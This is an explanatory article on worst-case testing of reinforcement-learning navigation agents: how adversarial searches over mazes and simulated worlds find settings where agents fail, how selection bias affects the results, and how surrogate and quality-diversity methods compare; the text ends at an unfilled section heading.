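# Searching for environments in which trained navigation agents fail

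## Navigation agents, mazes and what an average score hides

A navigation agent is a computer program that steers a real or simulated body through a space towards a goal. Since about 2016, researchers have trained many such agents with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They usually judge an agent by its average score over many randomly generated environments, and by that measure some agents navigate three-dimensional mazes as well as people do.

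An agent can reach a human-level average score and still fail almost every time in particular mazes. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, a study from the AI company DeepMind presented at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues used an automated search to find such mazes, some of which were surprisingly simple. Their approach, worst-case analysis, means looking for the environments with the lowest expected score instead of averaging over all of them.

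### How an agent learns to find its way

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each time step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward, which in a maze is zero most of the time. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, written π: a function that takes in the observation and puts out a probability for each available action. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of the quantity that training should make large, the return:

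Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In a maze, the designers attach a reward to the goal and perhaps smaller rewards to objects along the way. They don't give the agent a map or tell it what a wall is.

The "deep" part is that a neural network computes the policy. Many navigation agents learn by an actor-critic method, in which the network has two outputs: the policy (the actor) and an estimate V of the return to expect from the current state (the critic). After a stretch of play the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic predicted, and moves the network's weights in the direction

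∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Rₜ − V(sₜ)),

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action the agent took, and the ∇ term is the change of weights that makes this action more likely. Suppose the critic predicted a return of 4, and the agent turned left and went on to collect 10. The difference is +6, so the update makes a left turn more likely when the view looks like that. Had the agent collected only 1, the same update would have made a left turn less likely. Over many millions of steps a policy takes shape that reaches the goal. The updates come only from situations that the agent meets in training, however, and what it does anywhere else is a by-product.

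In a maze, unlike in chess, the agent never sees the whole environment at once. Two corridors can look identical from inside, and a goal the agent passed a minute ago is out of view. Designers therefore give the network a memory, most often an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component whose internal numbers carry over from one step to the next. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* presents a set of randomised mazes designed to measure memory separately from other abilities. The agent has to work out where it is from what it has seen over time, and recordings of a human player confirmed that the task requires building up and keeping memories.

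An agent can score well without memory when the maze never changes. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained an agent without memory in one small maze with one fixed goal, and it reached 83% of a professional game player's score. They suspected that it had stored the layout in its weights or learned to follow walls. Either strategy would work in that maze but be of little use in a new one.

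### The goal-finding task in DeepMind Lab

Most of the early work on mazes used DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D game platform built on the engine of the 1999 shooter Quake III Arena (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016, *DeepMind Lab*). At each step, the platform gives the agent a reward and a colour image of the view ahead, plus depth or velocity readings if the researcher wants them. The game then pauses until the agent chooses a movement or a change of gaze. On a desktop machine with a graphics card, the platform produced nearly 1,000 frames a second at 84 by 84 pixels, so an agent can get through many mazes in a day.

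In the goal-finding task, the agent starts at a random spot in a maze and earns points each time it reaches a goal. It then reappears somewhere else in the same maze and has to reach the goal again, until time runs out. In the version that Mirowski and colleagues used, the goal is worth 10 points, and scattered apples (1 point) and strawberries (2 points) reward exploration. The agent has eight actions. An episode lasts 3,600 steps in a small maze of 5 by 10 cells and 10,800 steps in a large one of 9 by 15. A good agent explores until it finds the goal, remembers where it was, and takes a short route back after every reset. The score therefore depends both on finding the goal and on getting back to it quickly.

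Some levels keep the maze and the goal fixed between episodes, and others move only the goal. In the levels that matter most here, an algorithm builds a new maze at the start of each three-minute episode. Creating game content with an algorithm and random numbers is called procedural generation. *Mix&Match* (2018) describes a DeepMind Lab level in which the layout, the positions of the apples and the visual theme all change every episode. An agent that rarely meets the same maze twice cannot rely on memorised layouts. DeepMind Lab also lets a designer write a maze as a plain text file, with an asterisk for each piece of wall and a P for a starting point, so a search program can edit one as easily as a person can.

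### Agent designs of 2016 to 2018, and of today

Many of these agents learn with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a method from the work of Mnih and colleagues cited above. It runs many copies of the agent in parallel on one machine, each in its own copy of the game, and all of them update one shared set of weights. Because the copies are in different situations, their updates are less correlated and learning is more stable. Mnih and colleagues tested A3C on randomly generated mazes with apples worth 1 point and a portal worth 10, in 60-second episodes. The agent averaged about 50 points, which they took as a sign that it had learned a reasonable strategy for exploring random mazes. They may well be right, but the same average could come from an agent that reaches the portal a few times in every maze or from one that scores very well in most mazes and almost nothing in some.

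Mirowski and colleagues built on A3C. They stacked two LSTMs, fed the agent its velocity, last action and last reward, and added side tasks to speed up learning, such as predicting how far away things are and recognising places it had visited. Their best design reached or passed the human score in two fixed mazes with fixed goals. When the goal moved between episodes, it got 91% of the human score in the small maze and 59% in the large one.

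Their results for that large maze show that an agent can have a higher average score and still fail outright more often. Over 100 test episodes, the highest-scoring agent averaged 109 points and found the goal at least once in 79 episodes. The agent without memory averaged only 77 points but found the goal in 93. An agent that returns to the goal quickly once it has learned where it is scores enough in its good episodes to make up for those in which it never finds the goal.

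Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) designed IMPALA for training on a much larger scale. It separates playing from learning. Many "actors" play and send their recorded experience to a central learner, at up to 250,000 frames a second, more than 30 times the rate of A3C on a single machine. By the time the learner processes a recording, its policy differs from the one that produced it. A correction called V-trace compensates for this lag. It weights each step by how likely the newer policy is to take the recorded action compared with the older one, and caps that ratio so that no single step dominates. Espeholt and colleagues used this method to train one agent, with one set of weights, on 30 DeepMind Lab tasks at once. MERLIN, another DeepMind agent from 2018, changed the memory instead. It writes compressed records of what it sees to an external store and reads them back later. It learns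 what to store largely by predicting its own observations, so it depends less on rare rewards.

All of these designs are now outdated. By 2025 researchers were training navigation agents in photorealistic simulators of homes and offices, such as Habitat and AI2-THOR, and on large collections of recorded robot data. Many of the resulting policies decide only where to move next, and a separate controller on the robot carries out the motion. Other current systems start from large models already trained on images and text, and follow instructions in ordinary language. Researchers still use mazes because they take little compute and are easy to control. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) uses one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A policy that goes to the corner earns nearly the same reward in training as one that goes to the cheese, and the two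 behave differently only in the unusual mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

### Expected score, failure probability and the worst case

Some notation makes the difference precise. Let x stand for an environment setting: everything fixed before an episode starts, such as the wall layout, the start, the goal and, for a robot, physical parameters like friction. In what follows x is usually one maze. Let P(x) be the probability of drawing that maze, which in practice means whatever the maze generator happens to produce. Now take a trained agent and freeze its weights. Its fortunes in one and the same maze can still vary from episode to episode, because the policy picks actions partly at random. Two numbers describe how it does there:

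- J(x), the expected score in maze x, averaged over the randomness within episodes;
- f(x), the failure probability, meaning the chance that the agent fails in an episode in maze x, for instance by never reaching the goal before time runs out.

Average-case performance is the mean of J(x) over mazes drawn from P, and worst-case performance is the lowest J(x) in a set X of allowed mazes:

J_avg = Σ P(x) J(x), summed over all x

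J_min = min J(x), over all x in X

If the agent scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, then J(x) = 1 − f(x), so the maze with the lowest expected score also has the highest failure probability. When the score also counts apples and repeated visits, a lower expected score can occur without a higher failure probability, as it did across the agents of Mirowski and colleagues.

P does not appear in the formula for the minimum, so a maze that the generator would produce once in a billion tries counts as much as a common one. This makes the worst case attractive to anyone worried about rare disasters, but it is also the standard complaint against it. X has to exclude mazes in which a wall seals off the goal, because otherwise the minimum is zero for every agent and therefore uninformative. A catastrophic failure here means a near-total failure in a maze where success is possible.

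Two agents with the same average failure rate of 2% can fail in different ways. Suppose agent A fails in 2% of its episodes in every maze, while agent B always fails in 2% of mazes and never fails in the rest. The highest f(x) is 0.02 for A and 1 for B, so after a failure, trying again in the same maze nearly always works for A and never works for B. A tester who runs one episode in each of 1,000 random mazes will see about 20 failures from either agent, and would have to run repeated episodes in the same maze to tell them apart.

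Rarer failures may not show up at all. Suppose that 1 maze in 1,000 always defeats the agent, and that a tester draws 1,000 mazes at random. The chance that none of them is a defeating maze is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37,

so more than a third of such tests would find no trace of the problem. If the defeating mazes make up 1 in 100,000, the chance of missing them all rises to about 0.99. (How to estimate such rates from fewer runs is a subject of its own.) The effect on the average score is tiny in both cases.

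The same arithmetic applies wherever an agent encounters some things much more often than others. In *Zipfian environments for reinforcement learning* (2022), the researchers used the IMPALA algorithm to train an agent in a virtual playroom with 50 objects, a few of them common and most of them rare. They evaluated it on objects in their training proportions and separately on the rarest 20%. If an object's frequency is proportional to one over its rank, the ten rarest of 50 objects make up only about 5% of all encounters. An agent could fail with all ten and still succeed about 95% of the time. Everett, Cobb and colleagues at the University of Oxford concluded more generally that average performance is not enough to understand how well or how badly agents trained on procedurally generated environments do.

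### Early evidence that training scores mislead

Three studies from 2018 and 2019 showed, without searching for mazes where agents fail, that success in training was little guarantee of success elsewhere. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) examined how far agents simply memorise. The mazes were flat grids seen from above, and the agent saw the whole map, so it did not need to remember what it had seen earlier. The easiest kind was an empty room of 9 by 9 cells; harder ones measured 13 by 13 and had obstacles or winding tunnels. Two objects gave +1 each, two others gave −1, and a key worth 0.1 ended the episode. An agent that had not taken the key after 200 steps lost a point. The best possible score was 2.1 in every maze.

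Zhang and colleagues trained A3C agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on separate ones from the same generator. They also ran a version in which the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes was random, a coin toss made once per maze. There was then no rule to learn, and an agent could score well in training only by memorising. For the empty rooms, and for agents with the usual convolutional network for images, the average scores of the top three agents were these:

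| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: unseen mazes | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: unseen mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the training score is perfect in every row, both for agents that fail in new mazes and for agents that master them. With random rewards, the agents still memorised 1,000 mazes almost without error. Zhang and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, adding noise during evaluation. They replaced a quarter of the agent's choices with its previous action, but agents that had overfitted to 10 mazes still scored well on those mazes, because the noise pushed them only slightly off course and they could correct for it. In one example, an agent that played a training maze almost perfectly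 achieved nothing in the same maze when it started from a different spot.

In the bottom row, the gap between training and testing closes with 10,000 training mazes, which is good news for ordinary purposes. But an agent that collected the full 2.1 in most mazes, and collected nothing and took the −1 penalty in the rest, could fail in about 1.5% of mazes before its average rounded down to 2.0.

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, went back to DeepMind Lab and first-person views. They took a simplified version of the agent of Mirowski and colleagues, generated 1,100 mazes, trained on up to 1,000 of them and kept 100 for testing. Increasing the number of training mazes from 10 to 100 raised the score on unseen mazes, but increasing it to 500 and then 1,000 brought no significant further gain. To see whether the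 agent used what it had learned about a maze, they divided the time it took to reach the goal on the first visit by its average time on later visits. A ratio above 1 means that the agent was faster on later visits. The ratio was generally above 1 in a fixed maze with a moving goal, but stayed close to 1 in unseen mazes, so there the agent was in effect exploring afresh after every reset.

Dhiman and colleagues then put the agent that had trained on 1,000 mazes into two very simple maps, each with just two routes to the goal. It took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in a square loop and 42.6% of the time in the other map, which is no better than chance (the second figure has an error of 35 points either way, so it is weak evidence). In the square, it mostly set off in whatever direction it was facing. These results hint at what Ruderman and colleagues found later, but the failure is milder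 because the agent still reached the goal when it took the longer route. The training mazes may explain the failure. They were made with a depth-first search algorithm, which in its standard form leaves exactly one route between any two points, so an agent trained on them would never have had to choose between two routes to the same place.

How an agent fails matters as well as how often. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, using 5 by 5 grids with one goal cell (+1) and one lava cell (−1). Running out of time after 50 steps scored zero. They counted a timeout as an acceptable failure and a step into the lava as a catastrophe, a looser use of the word than the one above, since a single unsafe event is enough. Average reward can hide the difference between these failures. An agent that reaches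 the goal in 90% of worlds and steps into the lava in 10% averages 0.8, and so does one that reaches the goal in 80% and times out in the rest.

Kenton and colleagues trained a standard deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action and takes the best one, until it had converged on its training worlds. Even after training on 1,000 worlds, it still walked into lava in some unseen ones, even though each world was only a grid of 25 cells with one red lava square. Combining nine separately trained networks, or adding a second network to veto dangerous moves, considerably reduced the number of catastrophes. Combining networks made no significant difference in CoinRun, a platform game in which a bad jump makes failure unavoidable several steps before the agent lands.

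None of the three groups searched for the worst case, because they were studying other questions. Zhang and Kenton and their respective colleagues wanted to know how much performance drops between training worlds and new worlds from the same generator. That drop is a difference between two averages over P, and it can be zero even if f(x) equals 1 in some maze that neither sample contains. Dhiman and colleagues did test outside their generator, but only on two maps they devised themselves, and people can guess only some of the places where an agent will fail. A larger random sample would have helped to find common failures but would hardly have helped to find rare ones. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) report that random sampling almost never found a maze where DeepMind's own navigation agents had a high failure probability,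 although a deliberate search showed that such mazes exist.

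## How a search for failing mazes works

A search for failing mazes uses the agent's scores in earlier mazes to choose the next one, whereas random sampling ignores those scores. The agent's weights stay fixed throughout. Researchers call the search adversarial because its goal is to minimize the agent's expected score, J(x). The adversary can be a few dozen lines of code that move walls.

### From random mazes to a failing one

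Ruderman and colleagues optimised over the structure of their mazes. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, describe the procedure as a local search, which modifies mazes from the generator and takes the agent's performance as its guide. "Local" means that each new maze is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one. In generic form, with letters for the quantities that the tester has to choose, a search of this kind goes as follows:

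```
Draw N mazes from the maze generator.
Repeat for T rounds:
    In each of the N mazes, run the agent for K episodes
        and average its scores.
    Keep the maze with the lowest average.
    Make N − 1 copies of it and alter a few walls in each.
        If an alteration cuts off the goal, try another.
    Use the kept maze and its copies in the next round.
Run fresh episodes in the last maze kept and report their average.
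```

Suppose that N is 10, K is 30 and T is 20 (these figures and the scores below are invented). In the first round, the agent reaches the goal in at least 27 of 30 episodes in each of nine mazes, but in only 22 in the tenth. The program keeps the tenth maze and makes nine copies, each with one or two walls changed. In most copies the agent does about as well as before. In one, a new wall hides a doorway that was visible from the corridor, and the agent succeeds in only 14 episodes. That copy becomes the parent of the next nine, and no step of the search requires a theory of why the agent fails.

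With these settings the search takes 10 × 30 × 20 = 6,000 episodes. A three-minute episode at 60 frames a second has 10,800 frames, so a desktop machine that produces 1,000 frames a second would need about 18 hours for all of them, plus the time for the agent's own computations. The episodes within a round can run in parallel on many machines, but the rounds must run in order because each one starts from the result of the one before.

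The search is useful only if similar mazes tend to have similar failure rates. It can then move from a maze with a 30% failure rate to a neighbour at 40%, then to one at 55%, and on towards a maze where the agent nearly always fails. If failing mazes had only easy neighbours, altering walls would be no better than drawing mazes at random. Kohli and colleagues report that their search succeeded, which suggests that similar mazes had at least somewhat similar failure rates.

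The search can also get stuck in a maze where every small change helps the agent, even if a much worse maze exists. The usual remedy is to restart from other random mazes. Even then, the result only gives an upper limit on J_min, the agent's true score in the worst maze. If the agent's true score is 0.02 in the maze the search finds, J_min is at most 0.02. If the search ends at 0.6, J_min could still be far lower.

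### Why the search does without gradients

Attacks on image classifiers usually calculate a gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. A maze can't be changed by tiny amounts, because each wall is either there or not. *Learning to Design Games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017, a different group from the one that studied overfitting) points out that the chance of moving between two neighbouring cells is therefore either 0 or 1. Requiring a path to the goal breaks up the set of allowed mazes further.

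To test a gradient-based search, they also built a maze with "soft walls". Each cell of a 5 by 5 grid had a probability of blocking an agent that tried to enter it. The probabilities had to add up to 1, and none could exceed 0.5. They vary smoothly, so a gradient exists. The two best arrangements give a probability of 0.5 to each of two cells, either right next to the start or right next to the end. A neural network that followed the gradient found one of these arrangements after roughly 400 rounds. For ordinary walls, they gave up this method for the one described below.

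First-person mazes add a difficulty because a wall affects the score only indirectly. It changes the images that the game engine draws, which change the network's actions, the agent's next position and the images after that, over thousands of steps. An ordinary game engine gives no derivatives for any of this, so the search that Kohli and colleagues describe is derivative-free. It only runs the agent and reads the score. It would work the same way on an agent with a different kind of memory, a hand-written program, or a system whose weights the tester cannot access. The drawback is that a whole episode yields only one noisy number.

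### Keeping the goal within reach

A program that alters walls needs to detect mazes in which the goal is sealed off. The simplest method is a flood fill, which starts at the goal and marks every open neighbouring cell, then every open neighbour of those, until it finds no new ones. If the agent's starting cell is unmarked, the program discards the maze. In the goal-finding task the agent reappears in different places, so every possible starting cell must be marked. The check takes far less time than one episode. It doesn't guarantee that the agent can reach the goal before time runs out, so a large maze may also need a limit on the length of the shortest path.

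Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked that each maze could be solved as they built it. Their program started with an empty grid and added walls one at a time, stopping before the first wall that would have separated the start from the end. Biagiola and Tonella needed different rules for their simulated car park of 20 spaces. No parked car could occupy the target space, and the agent's car had to start within set distances of the centre so that it had room to manoeuvre around the parked cars.

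A maze can pass every such check and still be one that the training generator would never have produced. For instance, if the generator always leaves exactly one route between two points, opening a single gap between two corridors creates a loop that the generator could not have made. Biagiola and Tonella note that the search by Ruderman and colleagues produces mazes that were impossible in training, whereas their own method applies the same validity rules as training did. Those rules determine which settings are allowed but not how often each one occurs, so a valid car park may still be extremely unlikely.

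Whether leaving the training range is a fault depends on the question being asked. Mazes with P(x) = 0 don't affect the agent's failure rate over the generator's output, so they are irrelevant to anyone measuring it. But Ruderman and colleagues wanted to know whether their agents had failed to generalise in any direction, and such mazes are useful evidence for that.

### Stripping a failing maze down

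The maze that comes out of a search is usually cluttered. It still has most of the walls of its random ancestor, and nobody can tell at a glance which of them matter. It may also simply be hard, in which case the agent's failure would not be much of a surprise. A second procedure deals with both problems by taking walls away for as long as the agent keeps failing:

```
Go through the inner walls of the failing maze in random order:
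    Remove the wall and run the agent for K episodes.
    If the failure rate falls below a set threshold,
        put the wall back.
Start over until a full pass removes nothing.
Run fresh episodes in the maze that remains.
```

Programmers do much the same when they cut a crashing input down to the shortest version that still crashes. Removing a wall can't close a path, so this stage doesn't need to check that the goal is reachable, as long as the start and the goal stay where they are. Kohli and colleagues report that the mazes kept their high failure probabilities even after many walls were removed, so difficulty in the everyday sense doesn't explain the failures well.

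The resulting maze is simple, but not necessarily the simplest one in which the agent fails. The agent may succeed when either of two walls is removed but fail when both are, and a procedure that tries removing one wall at a time will keep both. Trying the walls in a different random order can also produce a different maze, so it makes sense to run the procedure several times and see which features recur.

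### The lowest score is partly luck

Both procedures choose a maze by its score, which is an average over a limited number of episodes, so the chosen maze looks harder for the agent than it is.

Take ten mazes in which the agent's true success rate is exactly 0.5, so that none is worse than any other. The tester runs 30 episodes in each. The observed rates scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

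√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091,

and the lowest of ten such rates lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations below the middle:

0.5 − 1.54 × 0.091 ≈ 0.36.

The tester would report a maze with a success rate of 0.36, although no maze has a true rate that low. If the agent then played 30 new episodes in the same maze, its success rate would average 0.5, because the tester didn't use those episodes to choose the maze. Statisticians call this effect selection bias, or the winner's curse. It grows with the number of mazes, so the lowest rate among 100 mazes would average about 0.27. Running more episodes per maze reduces it. With 300 episodes in each of the ten mazes, the lowest rate would average about 0.46, but the tester would have to run ten times as many episodes.

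Luck of this kind is very unlikely to make a maze the agent often solves look like a catastrophic failure. If the true success rate is 0.5, the chance of 30 failures in a row is about one in a billion, so a search over a few thousand mazes would almost never find such a case. Luck can more easily make a low success rate look like zero. If the true rate is 0.1, the chance of 30 straight failures is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so a search that passes through a hundred such mazes will include around four in which the agent fails every time.

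The bias also affects which mazes the search keeps. Suppose the agent happens to solve a maze with a true success rate of 0.5 in only 10 of 30 episodes, and the program stores that score without running the maze again. A variant with a true success rate of 0.4 is harder for the agent, but it has only about an 18% chance of scoring below 10 and replacing the first maze. One lucky score can hold up progress for many rounds, so the search above reruns the kept maze in every round, which takes K extra episodes. Simplification carries the same risk, since each wall removed is another chance for a lucky result. If a tester requires 30 failures out of 30 and tries 50 removals that would each raise the true success rate to 0.1, about two of them will pass by chance.

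Running fresh episodes at the end removes the bias from the reported score, as long as the tester runs them once and accepts the result. Checking the five best candidates this way and reporting the lowest of their scores would bring back some of the bias.

### Other ways to search

Local search is one of several methods, which differ mainly in what the tester has to assume about failures and in what they use computing time for.

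| Method | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Failing mazes are common enough to turn up by chance | About 1/q mazes to find one of a kind that makes up a share q of them |
| Local search | Small alterations change the score gradually | Many episodes per round, in rounds that have to wait for each other |
| Learned maze designer | Failing mazes have patterns that a network can learn | Training a second network, with the agent's episodes as its data |
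| Search in a compressed space | The compressed descriptions cover the settings that matter | A large set of example settings and a generative model, before the search begins |
| Failure predictor | Failures seen earlier resemble those of the finished agent | A record of training, and real episodes for the best candidates only |
| Quality-diversity search | The tester can say in what respects failures should differ | Enough episodes to find a bad case in every category |

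Random sampling requires the fewest assumptions about how failures are arranged, and Biagiola and Tonella call it the current state of the practice. If the agent fails in 1 maze in 1,000, a tester will need 1,000 draws on average to find the first failure. At 30 episodes per maze, that is 30,000 episodes, five times as many as in the local search above. However, the share of failing mazes in a random sample is a fair estimate of their share in the generator's output, which a directed search alone does not provide. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) keeps the random draws but uses a learned failure predictor to choose which ones to run.

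### A network that designs mazes

For ordinary walls, Zhang, Wang and colleagues treated maze design as a reinforcement learning task. The tested agent had to walk from the top-left to the bottom-right cell of a grid and lost one point per step. The designer was a small convolutional network that took an unfinished maze as input and chose either a cell for the next wall or a signal to stop. Once the maze was complete, the agent played it several times. The designer's reward was the negative of the agent's average score, which equals the average number of steps it took. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made the designer more likely to place walls that had led to long walks.

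Designers trained against four kinds of agent, on grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 cells, produced four different kinds of maze. For an agent that always took the shortest path, the designer made long, narrow corridors without forks. For one that explored depth-first and turned back at dead ends, it made wide open areas with a single entrance, where the agent visited every cell twice. An agent that followed the wall on its right got zigzag walls in a highly symmetrical layout. The fourth agent, a deep Q-network with deliberately limited capacity and training, got mazes full of forks.

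The corridors reveal a weakness in the objective itself. An agent that always takes the shortest path makes no mistakes, so the designer could lower its score only by making the shortest path longer. A low score can mean that the agent did badly or that the maze is hard for everyone. Regret separates the two:

regret(x) = J*(x) − J(x),

where J*(x) is the best score that any agent could achieve in maze x. Suppose the shortest path takes 30 steps in one maze and 6 in another, and the agent needs 32 and 25 steps. A search for the lowest score picks the first maze, with −32 against −25. A search for the highest regret picks the second, with 19 against 2, and that is the maze in which the agent went wrong. In a small grid a program can calculate J* exactly. For an agent that sees only the view ahead and has to find the goal first, J* is much harder to pin down, because even a perfect explorer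 would sometimes turn the wrong way. Removing walls from a failing maze is a rough substitute, since it leaves a maze that anyone can see is easy.

A designer network must be trained on a great many mazes before it works well, and each maze requires several episodes. After that, it can generate new mazes without searching. Training also tends to be harder when the agent is learning at the same time, a problem that freezing the agent avoids. The designer's progress was steady against the three agents with fixed rules but erratic against the deep Q-network, which kept improving while the designer was being trained to exploit it.

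### Searching a compressed space of worlds

A maze with 100 cells that can each be wall or floor has 2^100 possible layouts, most of them a meaningless jumble. Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoided searching through layouts directly. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each example into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the example from that list. The search moves through the space of all such lists, called the latent space, and the decoder turns each list into a plausible world.

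*Optimising Worlds* tests this search in two games, and its longer version gives the details. In Particle Racing, one agent drives around a track, and leaving the track ends the episode with a heavy penalty. In Resource Harvest, four agents compete for resources that grow back faster when other resources are nearby. For each game, the autoencoder learned from 10,000 generated worlds to represent a world as ten numbers. The decoder did not always produce valid worlds, so a correction step replaced each racetrack with the most similar one from the ordinary track generator and gave every harvest world the same number of resources. Each world's score was the average over eight runs.

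The search used two derivative-free methods, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) and Bayesian optimisation. CMA-ES draws a batch of points, here 21 at a time, from a bell-shaped distribution in the latent space and scores the worlds they represent. It then shifts the distribution towards the best points and stretches or shrinks it to fit them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the scores so far, which predicts a score for every point in the space and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It next tries a point where the prediction is promising or the uncertainty is large. On the racetracks, Bayesian optimisation needed only a fifth as many samples, but CMA-ES found more of the very low scores. CMA-ES is the natural choice where an episode takes little compute, as in a simple maze.

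In both games, the search found worlds where performance was far below average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the racing agent averaged 0.87 over 1,000 random tracks but scored 0.13 on a track the search found. That track had many sharp corners, and the agent consistently crashed on it. In Resource Harvest, the total reward fell from an average of 0.61 to 0.05.

The track result is stronger evidence of a flaw in the agent than the harvest result is of a flaw in the group. The track came from the ordinary generator, so the agent could have met it in training, and a consistent crash there is plainly a failure of driving. In the harvest world, the search had spread the resources so far apart that they no longer helped each other grow back. Any group of agents would have gathered less there, and the score alone isn't enough to tell how much better a good group would have done. Searching for high rewards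 instead produced a world with few walls and tightly grouped resources, where the agents scored 0.92. This fits the idea that much of the variation in scores comes from the worlds themselves.

Eight runs per world is also a small sample. In a pass-or-fail task with a true success rate of 0.5 in every world, the lowest of 21 eight-run averages would be about 0.18 by chance alone. The games had finer-grained scores, so this figure doesn't apply to them directly, but a search with small samples still needs fresh runs at the end because its lowest average may be partly due to luck.

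Compressing a maze to ten numbers may preserve its general layout but not the exact position of each wall. If an agent's failure depends on a single doorway, a search in the latent space can miss it, while a local search that changes one wall at a time might find it.

### Predicting failures without running the agent

One test of a simulated robot or car can take tens of seconds, so running even a few thousand is slow. A surrogate model quickly predicts whether the agent would fail in a given setting. The search uses these predictions to choose the most promising candidates and runs only those in the simulator.

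Indago, a tool built by Biagiola and Tonella, uses records of the agent's own training episodes to train a classifier that predicts from a setting whether the agent will fail. To find new failures, Indago alters a setting to raise the predicted chance of failure. It uses a saliency method, which measures how strongly each part of the input affects the prediction, to choose what to change first. In the parking task, that might be the car's starting angle or the position of one parked vehicle. Across three tasks (parking, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car), Indago found 50% more failures than the earlier approach of sampling many settings and running those with the highest predicted risk.

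The weak point of the search is that the training record can be out of date. An agent improves as it learns, so it may end up passing settings that it failed earlier in training. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, checked this for the parking task by rerunning 4,547 recorded settings with the finished agent. The outcome changed in 91 of them. Failures were rare, with 132 in the whole record of 5,099 episodes, and 71 of the changes were from failure to pass, so more than half of the recorded failures were out of date. The other 20 changes were from pass to failure, so the agent had also got worse in places.

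DreamTest replaces the classifier with a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next in an environment and can play through whole episodes by itself. It learns from every step of the training record, including what the agent saw and did. Given a new setting, the model starts an imagined episode, predicts the agent's next action, predicts the result, and carries on until the episode is likely to be over. At every step t it estimates the probability dₜ that the episode ends there and a failure score yₜ between 0 and 1. The score of the imagined episode is

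Σ Sₜ₋₁ dₜ yₜ, summed over all steps t,

where Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the episode has lasted that long. Suppose an imagined drive has a 30% chance of ending at a sharp bend, with a failure score of 0.9, and otherwise ends at the finish with a failure score of 0.1. Its total is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. DreamTest averages this over several imagined episodes, since the same setting can play out in different ways.

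Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with earlier surrogates on parking, humanoid and driving tasks, giving every method the same number of real simulator runs. They counted only new failures, because some searches start from failures in the training record and may return them. The best combination of DreamTest and a search algorithm found 29% more failures than the best earlier combination in parking, 22% more in the humanoid task and 79% more in driving. These gains were not proportional to the improvement in prediction, measured by how well a model ranks failures above passes. Prediction improved most in parking, by 97%, compared with 39% in driving, where the gain in failures was much larger.

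None of these tasks is a maze, and the method may suit mazes less well. The world model would have to predict what an agent with a memory does over thousands of steps in a layout it has never seen, and a small error at one junction would put the predicted path in the wrong corridor. A search that maximises predicted failure also tends to select settings where the surrogate's prediction is too high, a form of the winner's curse, so every candidate needs a real run before it counts as a failure. The method saves the most when episodes take a lot of time or computation, so in a fast maze simulator it may be simpler to run the agent.

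### Collecting many different failures

Any search for a single worst case tends to keep finding similar cases. Once the local search has found a failing maze, most of the failing mazes it finds afterward are derived from that one and differ by a wall or two, so a hundred of them may all expose the same defect in the agent.

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of bad cases that differ from each other. MAP-Elites, a widely used algorithm for this, starts with a table whose axes are features that the tester chooses. For mazes, these could be the number of walls and the distance from start to goal. Each box holds one maze with those features, the one in which the agent has done worst so far. The program picks a maze from the table, alters it, runs the agent in it, and works out which box the new maze belongs in. The new maze goes in if that box is empty or if the agent does better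 in the maze already there. The finished table shows, say, whether the agent fails only in large mazes or also in small ones with hardly any walls.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applies MAP-Elites to agents that play simulated football against another team. The method, called MADRID, needs no gradients or knowledge of the agent's internals, and it avoids the compute-heavy tree search used in some earlier attacks on game-playing agents. The algorithm isn't specific to football, so it could also fill a table of mazes.

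The choice of axes matters because the search keeps only the lowest-scoring maze in each box, so when two different failures fall into the same box, one is lost. Selection bias also affects each box separately. A table with 100 boxes holds 100 lowest scores, each partly due to luck, so a tester who wants to rely on the whole table has to run new episodes in all 100 mazes.

A search can also aim for diversity as well as failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago to favor candidates that have a high predicted chance of failure and differ from the others. It measures how much their settings differ, but two mazes that look nothing alike can still expose the same bad habit, such as always turning left at a junction. Xu and colleagues therefore grouped failures by what the agent did during the episode. They varied the number of groups from 2 to 40, and at almost every number, the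 failures found with DreamTest covered the most groups.

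## What the search found in simple mazes

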